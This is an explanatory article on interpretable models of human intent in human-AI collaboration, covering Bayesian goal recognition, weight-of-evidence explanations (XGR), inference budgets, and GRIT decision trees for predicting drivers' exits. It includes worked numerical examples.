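# Interpretable models of human intent in human-AI collaboration: how they explain their inferences, what this costs in accuracy, and how the explanations are tested

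## What it means to model and explain a person's intent

An AI system that works with a person has to act on an estimate of what that person wants to achieve. The part of the system that produces this estimate is the intent model. From what the person does or writes, and from their surroundings, it infers goals that would explain their behavior. An intent model is interpretable if people can see which goal it inferred and why, so that they can check and correct the inference.

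Cooking is a common test case. When a person reaches for a pan, a robot helping in the kitchen must guess the dish before it can fetch anything useful. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses such a kitchen with 30 recipes, all varieties of pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothie or parfait. Pasta, stew and oatmeal all need a pan, so reaching for one makes these dishes more likely but doesn't show which of them the person is cooking. Stew and salad share most of their vegetables, so a cook who has gathered tomatoes and onions could be making either. The robot may not be able to tell which until late, when the cook puts the kale into the pan or the bowl.

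### Goals and the evidence for them

A goal is the outcome a person is trying to bring about. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from psychology, in which goals are "mental representations of desired future states". Intent can have a slightly narrower meaning. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) follows the American Psychological Association in defining it as a prior decision to perform a goal-directed action. Work on intent models seldom distinguishes the two, and for most purposes the words are interchangeable.

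The size of the goals varies much more than the wording. In the kitchen example above, a goal is a whole dish. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), which uses the kitchen video game Overcooked, an intention can be as small as picking up an onion. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) treats an intent as a place on a map that a player is heading for. Molinaro and colleagues want systems to represent the larger purpose behind a piece of office work. Goals can also be nested. A person may reach for a pan to boil water, in order to make stew, in order to feed guests, and a model may correctly infer that the person is making stew without being able to represent the goal of feeding guests. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that a system "infers intent" without knowing which goals it can choose from.

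Goal recognition is the task of assigning probabilities to a list of possible goals from observed behaviour. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024) describes several methods. Some match the behaviour against a library of known plans, some use a planner to work out what each goal would require, and others learn the link between behaviour and goals from large collections of recorded behaviour. In all of them, the probability of a goal given the observations is its posterior, which robotics papers often call the robot's belief. Ghose and colleagues start with all dishes equally likely and update after every action by Bayes' rule. Predictive accuracy is the share of cases in which the top-ranked goal is the true one. A neural network that estimates the posterior for their kitchen reached 83.86% accuracy on simulated action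 sequences held back from training, and they attribute the errors to steps that recipes share.

People also act on mistaken beliefs. Suppose the cook takes out a pan for a kale stew and goes to the fridge for the kale, unaware that someone finished it last night. A model that tracks only goals has to explain the trip by some dish the cook might be making. A theory-of-mind model also represents the person's beliefs and desires, so it can still rank stew as the most likely goal and record that the cook wrongly believed there was kale in the fridge. This structure comes from everyday psychology. Alshehri and colleagues recount that people explain a deliberate act by what the actor wanted and believed, and assume that the actor chose a sensible means.

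Oguntola and colleagues turned this structure into three connected modules. The first updates the person's beliefs from what the person has observed, the second derives an intent from those beliefs, and the third predicts the next action from both. They used 75 recorded runs of a search-and-rescue mission in the game Minecraft, in which two beeps meant that a critically injured victim was near. Some players never learned what the beeps meant. A player who walks on after two beeps may have decided against treating critical victims, or may not know that one is there. A model must represent the player's beliefs to distinguish these explanations. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) proposes a practical use for inferred beliefs: a system should detect when teammates' beliefs about the situation have diverged and step in to align them.

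### Whose goal needs explaining

Research on readable goals covers both machines inferring a person's goal and, often, people inferring a machine's, and the two share much of their vocabulary. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the terms used when a person is inferring the machine's goal. Behaviour is explicable when it comes close to what an observer expects for a known goal, predictable when it leaves little doubt about which plan will follow, and legible when it narrows down which goal the agent is pursuing. For example, a robot moves legibly when it swings wide towards a cup so that nobody thinks it is going for the plate. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports an experiment in which 300 online workers watched recorded moves and named the player's goal. They were more accurate when the AI's training had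 rewarded moves that people could interpret.

An interpretable intent model infers a person's goal and explains that inference. Alshehri and colleagues distinguish this from making an agent's behaviour self-explanatory, which doesn't explain why a goal recogniser inferred one goal over another. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue that a trustworthy robot needs both "human awareness", the ability to interpret people, and "transparency", the ability to be understood by them.

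Assistive robot arms combine the two directions. A person with a motor impairment steers the arm with a joystick while the system infers which object the person wants and helps to reach it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, point out that such an arm has no goal of its own, so a legible movement reveals what the system has inferred about the user. In a simulation with two neighbouring objects, they stopped each trial halfway and asked 20 participants which object the system had inferred. With ordinary assistance, participants were right in 54% of trials, barely better than chance. With legible movement, they were right in 96% or 99%, depending on how heavily the system weighted legibility. The gain is large, but two objects make an easy test, and the movement shows which object the system inferred without showing why.

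### Reasons built in and reasons added later

A posterior over dishes has the same limit. In the kitchen of Ghose and colleagues, there were too many possible orders of action to look up, so they used a neural network to estimate the probabilities. Any cook would understand a screen that showed "stew 60%, salad 30%", but it would not show how four layers of network arithmetic led from the onions to the 60%.

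Designers can deal with this by building the model so that its intermediate steps have a human meaning, or by leaving the model as it is and explaining it afterwards. Oguntola and colleagues prefer the first approach. They note that many common saliency methods, which highlight the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most, turned out to depend on neither the model nor the data. Methods that look for human concepts in a trained network tend to rely on the assumption that the network's concepts are neatly separated, which may be false.

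The same paper describes how building meaning into a model can fail. If a designer connects three neural modules called belief, desire and action and trains the whole chain to predict actions, nothing forces the desire module's output to represent an intent, despite its name. Oguntola and colleagues therefore wrote the belief and action modules as fixed rules, trained only the desire module, and required its outputs to be places on the map.

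Either sort of explanation can be convincing and false. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it seems right to people. Suppose a kitchen assistant displays "salad, because you took out the kale", which sounds sensible, but the model really ranked salad first because it was half past twelve and this household usually eats salad for lunch. If the cook wants something else and puts the kale back, the ranking will not change. An explanation that cited the time of day would have sounded odd but been far more useful.

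Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations written by language models may persuade while failing to reflect the system's internal reasoning. This risk is greater for explanations added afterwards, because a separate procedure produces them. Basing explanations on the way people explain things does not remove the risk. Alshehri and colleagues analysed 864 explanations of game players' behaviour in order to build machine explanations from the concepts people use. This is a good reason to expect that people will understand the result, but whether it is faithful depends on how the system computes it. Asking people if an explanation makes sense cannot establish that it is faithful. Researchers can test this directly by changing the supposed reason and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

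### What an audit looks for

An audit of an intent model checks which goal the system inferred, on what grounds, and whether both are correct.

A model's most obvious error is to infer the wrong goal, such as ranking salad first when the cook is making stew. Predictive accuracy measures these errors. Some of them occur because people switch dishes halfway, while many methods infer the goal once and treat it as fixed, as Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) observe in *I've Changed My Mind*. Identifying a wrong goal requires knowing the right one. An experimenter can assign the recipe in a laboratory kitchen, but Molinaro and colleagues write that verified goals are rare in office work, and that people's own statements are an imperfect standard because their objectives are incomplete or still changing. They cite an earlier study in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised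 as important.

A model can also infer the right goal for the wrong reason, and the inference is still scored as correct. The lunchtime model above will correctly name salad all week, then be wrong on the first Sunday the family cooks stew at noon. Only by examining the model's reasons can someone foresee that error. *Explainable Goal Recognition* (2023) answers the question "why this goal?" with the observation that most favours the goal over the alternatives. An auditor can then judge whether kale in the bowl is a good reason to expect salad.

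Sometimes the true goal is missing from the list. Suppose the list holds only stew, pasta and oatmeal, all equally likely at the start, and the cook, who is making a curry, reaches for the curry paste. Suppose also that people do this 2% of the time when making stew, 1% when making pasta and 0.1% when making oatmeal. The probabilities over the list must add up to one, so the posterior is about 65% for stew, 32% for pasta and 3% for oatmeal. The model assigns stew a fairly high probability even though reaching for curry paste was unlikely for every goal on the list.

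In *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021) add a hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is right. It starts with a low probability and gives every action the same small chance. They designed it for people watching a robot, but it would help here too. In the curry example, suppose "some other dish" starts at 10% and each listed dish at 30%, and "some other dish" gives each of twenty possible actions a one-in-twenty chance. After the curry paste, stew is at 42% and "some other dish" at 35%. After a second step just as unusual, "some other dish" leads with 62%. The model still cannot identify the dish as curry, but it no longer rates stew as the most likely.

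Another remedy is to leave the list of possible goals open. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes dishes that fit the cook's words and actions, and drops those that later steps no longer support. When the robot is uncertain enough to justify interrupting, it asks a question, such as whether the cook wants red or white sauce.

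Designers and users are in different positions to find these faults. Before release, a designer can test the model on many cases whose true goals are known, count its errors, examine its internals and intervene on it. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), which concerns language models in general, describes auditing as two loops in which the auditor probes for failures and then uses them to revise an understanding of how the model behaves. Such an audit is the most likely way to discover that a model is right for the wrong reasons, since any single case of this looks like a success. It can fail to reveal goals missing from the model's list, because the test cases often come from the same list. Ghose and colleagues tested their network on the same 30 recipes it had trained on, so its score of 83.86% doesn't show how it would handle any other dish.

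A user audits a single case in the middle of the task. Users know roughly what the goal is, so if the system displays its inference, they can quickly spot a wrong goal, and they can spot a missing one if the display shows the whole list. They usually can't judge whether the displayed reason is the real one. Mazzola and colleagues note that insights from inside a neural network are often too technical for users, and recommend simplified explanations for users and detailed ones for developers. Users can still correct the system's inferences. Molinaro and colleagues propose that systems present inferred goals as candidates for people to revise, and *IntentLint* (2026), a tool for data analysts, displays inferred intent as rules that the analysts can edit.

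The user's check matters most when the system is confident and wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test that case with their robot arm, but they caution that users could find it harder to ignore firm, legible help towards the wrong object.

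## Inferring goals with a planner and explaining them by weight of evidence

A planner is a program that finds an efficient sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. Inverse planning uses a planner to work backward from observed actions to the goal that would make them a sensible plan. Since plans are made of steps that people can read, a designer can trace the result back to individual actions and then use a statistical formula to measure how much each one counted.

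### From plans to probabilities

Inverse planning applies Bayes' rule to goals:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left is the posterior, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal would act as the person did. The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person acts. The system multiplies likelihood by prior for every goal on its list, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the posteriors add up to one.

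The prior can come from records of what the person usually does, or the designer can make all goals equally likely. The likelihood is harder to obtain, and this is where the planner helps. People tend to choose cheap means to their ends, so an action that begins a cheap plan for a goal should be more probable than one that makes the plan longer. A common way to turn this into numbers is the Boltzmann model of noisy rationality, which Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, count among the most widely used models of imperfect decision-making. It gives the probability of an action a in a situation s as:

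P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × R(s, a))

R(s, a) is the value of the action for the person's goal. It can be the negative of the lowest cost of any plan that starts with that action. The number β sets how closely the person keeps to the best action. When β is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches one.

Suppose a stew takes ten steps if the cook fetches a pan first, and twelve if the cook fetches a salad bowl first and has to put it back. For a salad, the step counts are reversed. With β at 1, a cook making stew fetches the pan first 88% of the time, and a cook making salad does so 12% of the time. If the two dishes are equally likely beforehand, seeing the cook fetch the pan first raises the probability of stew to 88%. If the household eats salad four days out of five, that probability reaches only 65%. With β at 0.1, meaning a much more erratic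 cook, the same observation raises the probability of stew from 50% to just 55%. The step counts, the prior and β all have a meaning outside the model, so a designer who disagrees with the result can look for the number that is wrong.

Some systems get their likelihoods without computing plan costs. Ghose and colleagues give each recipe a "policy bank", a collection of different ways a cook might make it. The probability of the next action is its average probability across the bank. This suits recipes whose steps can come in many orders, provided the bank includes the cook's preferred order.

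### Comparing the best plan with the plan so far

Alshehri and colleagues infer goals with a planner-based method called the Mirroring algorithm, named after the mirror neuron system, which matches actions a person sees to actions the person performs. Before any actions are observed, the algorithm uses the planner to find the best plan from the starting point to each goal. After each observed action, it finds the best way to reach each goal from the current position and adds this to the actions so far. The result is the best complete plan for that goal that includes everything the person has done. If this plan is as good as the original, the person has done nothing wasteful for that goal. The worse it is than the original, the less likely the goal becomes.

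Their running example is a grid of 45 numbered cells, in five rows of nine. An agent starts in cell 19, at the left end of the middle row, and may be heading for g1, g2 or g3. Every move has the same cost. The agent moves right seven times, to cell 26, and then up to cell 17. For the first four moves the best routes to all three destinations coincide, so the goals remain equally likely. At cell 23 the best route to g1 turns up, but the agent continues right. After this fifth move, the posteriors are 0.36 each for g2 and g3 and 0.27 for g1. They change to 0.38 each and 0.23 after the sixth move, and to 0.40 each and 0.20 after the seventh.

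These figures fit a simple rule, although the rule is reconstructed from the published numbers. Each goal's score is the length of the shortest plan that reaches it, divided by the length of the shortest such plan that contains the observed moves. If g1 is six moves from the start, the fifth move lengthens its plan to eight, because the agent would have to turn back. The score is then 6/8, or 0.75, for g1 and 1 for each of the others. Dividing each score by their sum, 2.75, gives 0.27 for g1 and 0.36 for each of the others. The next two moves lengthen the plan for g1 to ten and then twelve, and the rule again gives the published posteriors. A reader can therefore check the 0.27 by counting steps on the grid.

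### Measuring how much an action counts

The posteriors show which goal leads, but not which of the person's actions put it there. For this, Alshehri and colleagues turned to the weight of evidence, a measure they take from the statistician I. J. Good. It is the logarithm of how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

weight of evidence = log [P(observation | g) / P(observation | g′)]

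Here g is the goal the system favours and g′ is a rival. A positive weight supports g, a negative one supports g′, and an observation that is equally likely under both has a weight of zero. By Bayes' rule, the weight equals the log-odds of g against g′ after the observation minus the log-odds before it. The weights of successive observations therefore add up, as long as each is conditional on the earlier observations.

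In the example of the pan and the bowl, the pan's weight for stew against salad is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0. The household's habit of eating salad contributes −1.4. The sum is 0.6, which corresponds to the 65% probability of stew. An explanation in this form lists the habit and the pan separately. It would have shown that the kitchen assistant predicted salad because of the time of day, and not because of the kale, which was the reason it gave.

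The eXplainable Goal Recognition model (XGR) applies this measure to goals. *Explainable Goal Recognition* introduced the model in 2023, and Alshehri and colleagues extended the work a year later. They had collected people's explanations of game play, which often picked out one revealing move. For example, one person watching a player push boxes around a warehouse inferred that the player was about to push a box down because it had stepped above the box. Alshehri and colleagues call such a move an observational marker, and XGR uses the weight of evidence to find it.

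XGR takes four inputs:

- the sequence of observed actions;
- the goals that the recogniser ranks first, called the predicted goals;
- the remaining goals, called the counterfactual goals;
- the posterior of every goal after each action.

XGR can compute its scores from any recogniser that outputs posteriors, not only Mirroring. However, the scores only identify the actions after which the posteriors favoured a goal. Explaining why they favoured it still requires a recogniser whose own steps are readable.

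For each action, and for each pair of a predicted goal g and a counterfactual goal g′, XGR computes:

score = log [P(g | actions so far) / P(g′ | actions so far)]

To answer "Why g?", it selects the action with the highest score, and to answer "Why not g′?", the action with the lowest score against that rival. It then adds what the person would have done instead, by having a planner find a route to g′ from the situation just before the selected action and reporting the first step.

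On the grid, the eighth move, up to cell 17, distinguishes g2 from g3 and leaves g2 as the leading goal. The table tracks how g2 compares with g1. The papers do not report the last column or the two posteriors in the last row, but these values follow from the published figures.

| Move | P(g2) | P(g1) | XGR score | Separate contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth: right, 23 to 24 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
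| Sixth: right, 24 to 25 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Seventh: right, 25 to 26 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Eighth: up, 26 to 17 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.85 | 0.16 |

The highest score is 0.85, so XGR's answer to "Why g2?" is that the agent moved up from cell 26 to cell 17. The lowest score against g1 is 0.28, so the answer to "Why not g1?" is that the agent moved right from cell 23 to cell 24 and would have moved up to cell 14 if g1 had been the goal. The only score against g3 is 0.18, for the eighth move. XGR's explanation is that an agent heading for g3 would have moved right to cell 27 at that point.

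Statements of this last kind can be checked by giving the recogniser the alternative move and looking at its output. Alshehri and colleagues point out that the step to cell 27 also lies on a roundabout route to g2, so it would not rule g2 out. It would still put g3 ahead under Mirroring, because the plan for g2 would grow from nine moves to eleven while the plan for g3 would stay the same length.

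### Which action mattered most

The scores in the table are cumulative, so the 0.85 next to the eighth move is the total for all eight. Good's definition subtracts the log-odds before the observation, but XGR's formula leaves this term out because it assumes that all goals start equally likely. That is correct for the first action. After that, earlier actions may already have shifted the odds, and without the subtraction the score includes their evidence too.

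Subtracting each score from the next gives the actions' separate contributions, which are about 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16. On this calculation, which neither paper makes, the fifth action, where the agent walked past the turning to g1, did most to favour g2 over g1. XGR selects the eighth, which contributed least of the four. The contributions shrink because, under the reconstructed rule, each move adds two steps to the route to g1, and two steps make less difference to a longer route.

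If the evidence for the leading goal keeps growing, the total is always highest at the end, so XGR will present the person's last action as the most important one and give it as the answer to "Why?" In a published example from the warehouse puzzle game Sokoban, with eight observed moves, XGR's ranking for the "why" question lists the moves in reverse order, from the eighth to the second. Suppose a cook takes out the oats, then the salt, then a spoon, and each makes oatmeal a little more likely. XGR would give the spoon as the reason for predicting oatmeal, even if nearly all the evidence came from the oats.

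XGR's answers to the "why not" question show the opposite tendency. When evidence grows steadily, the first action that set the two goals apart has the lowest score. On the grid this is the fifth move, which also makes the largest separate contribution, so XGR does report that action, but in answer to "why not" rather than "why".

Even so, the eighth move is a reasonable answer to "Why g2?" in this example. It is the only evidence against g3, and Good's definition also selects it if the question is why the agent is going to g2 rather than to either of the other goals. Its contribution against the two rivals together is about 0.17, compared with 0.13 for the fifth move. Human annotators also chose the same actions as XGR in most of the Sokoban scenarios that Alshehri and colleagues gave them. But XGR does not compute this contribution, so it will not always select the same action as Good's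 definition. This matters to someone auditing a wrong inference, because the separate contributions lead to the action that misled the system, while the cumulative ones often lead to the latest action. The correction is small. Alshehri and colleagues derive the full formula, which keeps the earlier odds, in an appendix, and a designer could apply it at every step by using the previous posterior as the new prior.

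### The cost in running time

Alshehri and colleagues timed XGR together with Mirroring on 182 problems from eight standard goal-recognition domains. Explaining the result added between 1.5% and 12% to the running time in seven of the domains. It added 45% in the eighth, Intrusion, where recognition and explanation together took only 0.69 seconds. The slowest explanations, for Zeno-Travel, took 8.9 seconds.

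Replanning for the counterfactual action took between 70% and almost 100% of the added time. The scores add very little time because the recogniser has already computed the posteriors. A system could therefore answer "Why?" immediately and work out what the person would have done otherwise only when someone asks.

Recognizing the goal takes more time than explaining it. Mirroring calls the planner for each goal at the start and again after every action, so the grid example, with three goals and eight moves, needs 27 calls. Including the explanation, the average problem took 0.14 seconds in the simple Kitchen domain but more than three and a half minutes in Zeno-Travel, which is far too slow for an assistant that has to help in the middle of a task.

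Alshehri and colleagues expect faster planners, especially ones built for a particular domain, to reduce these times. The neural network of Ghose and colleagues avoids the problem, but they needed 300,000 sample action sequences to train and test it, and its estimates come without plan costs to inspect. XGR could still use those estimates to score the cook's actions, but it could not explain the estimates themselves.

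### When the true goal is not on the list

The weight of evidence does not help to detect a missing goal. In the earlier example, where curry was missing from the list, the probability of reaching for curry paste was 2% if the goal was stew and 1% if it was pasta. The action's weight for stew against pasta is therefore log 2, or 0.69. XGR would present the action as a reason for predicting stew, with a score as high as g2's against g1 after seven moves. Because the formula uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, the score would be the same if they were 80% and 40%. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the score that both goals explained the action badly.

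A planner-based recogniser has the missing information before it scales the cost ratios to add up to one. On the grid, the agent never wastes a step on the way to g2, so the cost ratio for g2 stays at 1 throughout. If the ratios for all three goals had dropped to, say, 0.6, none of the goals would explain the agent's behaviour well. Scaling hides this, but a designer could show the best unscaled ratio alongside the posterior to warn users when no goal fits well.

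However, the warning would be ambiguous, because the ratios can be low for every goal either when the person wants something else or when the person is pursuing a listed goal inefficiently.

### When people do not plan as the model assumes

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends on how good the action really is, not on how hard that is to work out, so every poor choice is treated as noise. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. In a second maze, the orange star is no further away but the route takes a harder search to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. The Boltzmann model cannot account for this change, because the stars' true values are the same in both mazes. A system that relied on the model might conclude that the agent prefers the blue star.

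Their alternative models each agent as having a latent inference budget, which is the number of steps it spends planning before it acts on the best answer so far. The system estimates both the budget and the agent's goals from behaviour. Planning afresh for every possible budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use procedures that can stop at any point and still return an answer. A single run to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

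Jacob and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each agent looking between one and twenty moves ahead. Their model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves correctly, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. It also recovered the agents' budgets almost exactly. But they had generated these agents with the same search procedure that their model assumes, so the experiment shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

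The advantage nearly disappears on data from people. One test used 948 games in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener must work out which one. The budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when it estimated budgets by players' skill, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann model. It did slightly worse than the Boltzmann model when it estimated budgets by the difficulty of the round (82.7% against 83.5%). In chess, it predicted 44.17% of moves when it grouped players by strength, against 43.77% for an established method of modelling differences between players. The chess result is weak evidence about goal inference, because everyone knows that the players want to win.

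The budgets are more useful for explanation than for accuracy. In chess, the estimated budgets rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time allowed for each move, as expected if they measure how far people plan. With these estimates, a system can attribute a strange move to limited planning without revising its inference about the goal. Limited planning also calls for different help than a different goal would. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the agent in the maze might need only a hint at the start of the route.

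People can also be careful in carrying out a task but haphazard in choosing the next one. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) models the two separately, with a rationality rate for each. In the test, a simulated person and an AI agent share nine subtasks in a maze, each of which is to reach a certain cell. The rate for single moves is set to 0.9, which means the person makes the best of the four possible moves with probability 0.925 and each of the others with probability 0.025. The other rate applies to the choice of the next subtask. At 0.5, half of the probability follows a simulation of where a mostly rational person would go next, and the other half is spread evenly over the remaining subtasks.

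When the person completes a subtask, the system drops the old posterior and computes a new one for the next subtask. It can therefore follow a person through a series of goals, unlike a recogniser that assumes one fixed goal. It needs a complete list of subtasks in advance, and the designers set both rates themselves.

As the system observed more of the simulated person's movements, the probability it gave to the true subtask rose towards 1, but this made almost no difference to how well the pair worked together. The average reward was 775.21 with inferred intent, 776.07 when the agent knew the true intent, and 773.42 when it had no information about intent. The gain from inference was therefore smaller than the two-point penalty for a single step. Lin and colleagues had trained their agent to act well under every degree of uncertainty, which probably explains why it could manage without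 knowing the person's goal. A simpler agent that always acted on the most probable subtask gained more from inference, averaging 763.13 with it and 754.47 without it. Good results in a joint task are therefore weak evidence that a system has inferred the right goal, and an auditor should examine the posterior directly.

### Making the next action more revealing

The recognisers above wait for the person to do something informative. Ghose and colleagues designed their robot to make this happen sooner. They call a situation a critical decision point if people with different goals would take different actions there. To find such points, they compare the predicted next actions for every pair of goals and add up the differences. Any action the person takes at a critical decision point will carry a large weight of evidence for some goals over others.

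When the cook could be making either stew or salad, the robot fetches the remaining ingredients that both dishes need, because if it guessed, it might wrongly put the vegetables into the pan. The cook soon has few neutral steps left and has to add the kale to either the pan or the bowl, which reveals which dish it is. The robot chooses its actions by looking four actions ahead and following the five most likely options at each step, which gives up to 625 possible futures. It scores these futures by how informative the cook's next action would be and by whether the robot's own actions would be useful for many recipes. The second criterion protects the cook from bad help while the robot is still unsure.

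In simulation, making one of the 30 recipes took 18.7 steps on average. With this robot, the pair needed 0.70 extra steps. They needed 7.02 with a robot that chose actions mainly for the information they would yield, and 11.0 with one that inferred the goal but did not steer the cook. With a version that ignored the history of the interaction, they needed 9.46. The test was easier than a real kitchen would be, because the simulated cooks never changed their minds and followed the same recipe descriptions that Ghose and colleagues used to build the robot's policy bank. The trials with a physical robot were two case studies in which one of the researchers played the cook. The pair needed one extra step in the first and three in the second, compared with seven to ten for the other methods.

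Steering does not remove the failures described above. The robot's inference still depends on a complete list of goals and a person who sticks to one of them, so the robot could not recognise the curry however it arranged the kitchen. The computation also grows quickly as the robot plans further ahead. Looking six actions ahead instead of four would multiply the number of futures by 25.

It also complicates the explanation. "Stew, because you put the kale in the pan" would be accurate, but the cook may have reached for the kale then because the robot had left little else to do. To judge how strong the action is as evidence of the cook's goal, an auditor needs a record of both the robot's and the cook's actions.

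## Inferring drivers' goals with decision trees

A self-driving car about to pull out at a junction has a fraction of a second to judge which exit an approaching driver will take. Inverse planning can make this judgement and give a reason for it, but running a planner for every exit and every nearby car takes too long. A decision tree is much faster. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, learned from recorded examples, that leads to a number. *GRIT* (Goal Recognition with Interpretable Trees), by Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021), builds a goal recogniser from such trees that is simple enough for a program to prove statements about how it will behave.

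### Inverse planning in traffic

GRIT grew out of a planner called IGP2, which Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, designed for the same task. IGP2 assumes that every driver is heading for one of a few places, such as the exits of a junction, and gets there by combining manoeuvres from a fixed list: following a lane, changing lane, turning, giving way and stopping. Like the Mirroring algorithm, it compares an ideal route to each exit with a continued route that includes the car's movements so far. The likelihood of the exit is:

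exp(reward of continued route − reward of ideal route)

The reward depends on driving time, jerky movement, sharp curves and the distance to the car in front. If a driver has lost no reward on the way to an exit, that exit's likelihood is 1. If a detour has lowered the reward by two units, the likelihood is 0.14. The reasons for an inference come from the same comparison. In one simulated scene, a car ahead moves from the left lane to the right, and IGP2 raises the probability that the car will leave at the next exit, because the lane change would make no sense for a driver going straight on.

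Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 only in simulation. In every run, the probability it assigned to the other car's true destination rose as it observed more of that car's movements. At one junction, a self-driving car using IGP2 finished in 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 12.9 seconds for one that always waited for oncoming traffic to clear. A version that acted only on the most probable goal was slightly faster in some scenes, but when the other driver did something unexpected it collided in 2–3% of runs, while the version that used the whole posterior never did. The simulations favoured IGP2 because the simulated drivers chose from the same list of manoeuvres that it used to explain their behaviour.

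### How GRIT scores an exit

GRIT keeps the exits and Bayes' rule but replaces the planner with trees. It starts by listing the exits that a car can legally reach from its present position, using a road map on which Brewitt and colleagues had marked the exits by hand. For each exit it then computes nine features:

- the length of the path to the exit, and whether the car is in the correct lane for it;
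- the car's speed, acceleration and angle within its lane;
- the distance and speed of the vehicle in front;
- the distance and speed of any oncoming vehicle.

GRIT has a separate tree for each combination of exit and manoeuvre (straight on, left turn, right turn or U-turn). Drivers coming from the west may only need to carry on to reach an exit that drivers from the north reach by turning across traffic, and a single tree covering both would be harder to read. The features lead through the tree's questions to one of its end points, or leaves, which holds the likelihood:

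L = (w₁ × n₁) / (w₁ × n₁ + w₀ × n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of training samples at the leaf in which the driver had this goal, and n₀ is the number in which the driver had a different goal. The weight w₁ is the total number of samples divided by the number with the goal, and w₀ is the total divided by the number without it.

Suppose there are 1,000 samples and the driver had the goal in 200 of them. The weights are then 5 and 1.25. A leaf that holds 60 samples with the goal and 40 without has a likelihood of 300/(300 + 50), or 0.86. This is higher than the 60% one would get by counting, because the weights correct for the goal being rare. The leaf holds 30% of all samples with the goal and only 5% of the others, so reaching it is six times as probable for a driver with the goal. (GRIT also adds a small constant to each count, which the example leaves out.)

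To explain a likelihood, Brewitt and colleagues give each branch a weight, which is the likelihood after the question divided by the likelihood before it. Every tree starts at 0.5, and multiplying this by the weights along the path gives the likelihood at the leaf. At a T-junction in their data, one path in the tree for "straight on" ends at 0.291 because the car is in the correct lane (weight 1.97) but points more than 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, to the left (weight 0.30).

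These weights are easy to misread. A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so a weight at the top of the tree cannot exceed 2, and 1.97 is close to the maximum. It corresponds to odds of more than 50 to 1 for going straight on. Brewitt and colleagues do not convert the weights to weight of evidence, but on that scale the lane counts for about +4 and the angle for about −5. The lane therefore nearly cancels out the angle, which a user would not guess from comparing 1.97 with 0.30.

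### What an explanation from the tree leaves out

The tree supplies only the likelihood in Bayes' rule. GRIT estimates the prior from how often drivers in the training data had that goal. In the example above, the prior is 0.2. Suppose there is one other exit, with a prior of 0.8 and a likelihood of only 0.3 from its own tree. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.17 for the first exit and 0.24 for the other, so the first exit's posterior is about 0.4. GRIT would rank it below the other exit, even though its tree gave it a much higher likelihood. An explanation that quotes only the trees would favor the first exit and omit the prior, which is the reason GRIT ranked the other exit higher.

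Figures that Brewitt and colleagues published for the T-junction show how much the priors can matter. For one car, the trees gave "straight on" a likelihood of 0.049 and "turn left" 0.924, but the posteriors were 20% and 80%. With equal priors, the posterior for "straight on" would have been only 5%. The priors must therefore have favoured "straight on" by nearly five to one. The paper does not give this ratio, but it follows from the other figures. A complete explanation would list the prior next to the branches.

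### Proving how the trees will behave

Anyone can read one path through a tree, but the whole model is harder to read because GRIT learned 47 trees for the four sites in its test. A path can include up to seven questions, so each tree can have as many as 128 leaves, and a posterior depends on the leaves of several trees. Brewitt and colleagues therefore used a solver to check the model. A solver is a program that determines whether any set of values can satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic statements.

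Each tree is translated into logical statements that a solver can check. Every question in the tree gets a variable that is true if the car's features lead to that question. After the first question, a variable is true only if the previous question's variable is true and its answer leads to the current question. The leaf reached determines the likelihood, and further statements compute the posterior. The designer then specifies a property the model should have and asks the solver to find a case that violates it. If there is none, the property holds for every possible combination of feature values, including those that never occurred in the data. Otherwise, the solver returns the values that violate it. Checking a property took 65 milliseconds per tree on average.

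| Property | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A car in the left-turn lane is most likely to turn left | T-junction | Holds |
| A car in the straight-on lane is most likely to go straight on | T-junction | Fails |
| A car in the straight-on lane goes straight on with a probability above 0.2 | T-junction | Holds |
| The leading goal never becomes less probable as the car gets closer, all else being equal | T-junction | Fails |
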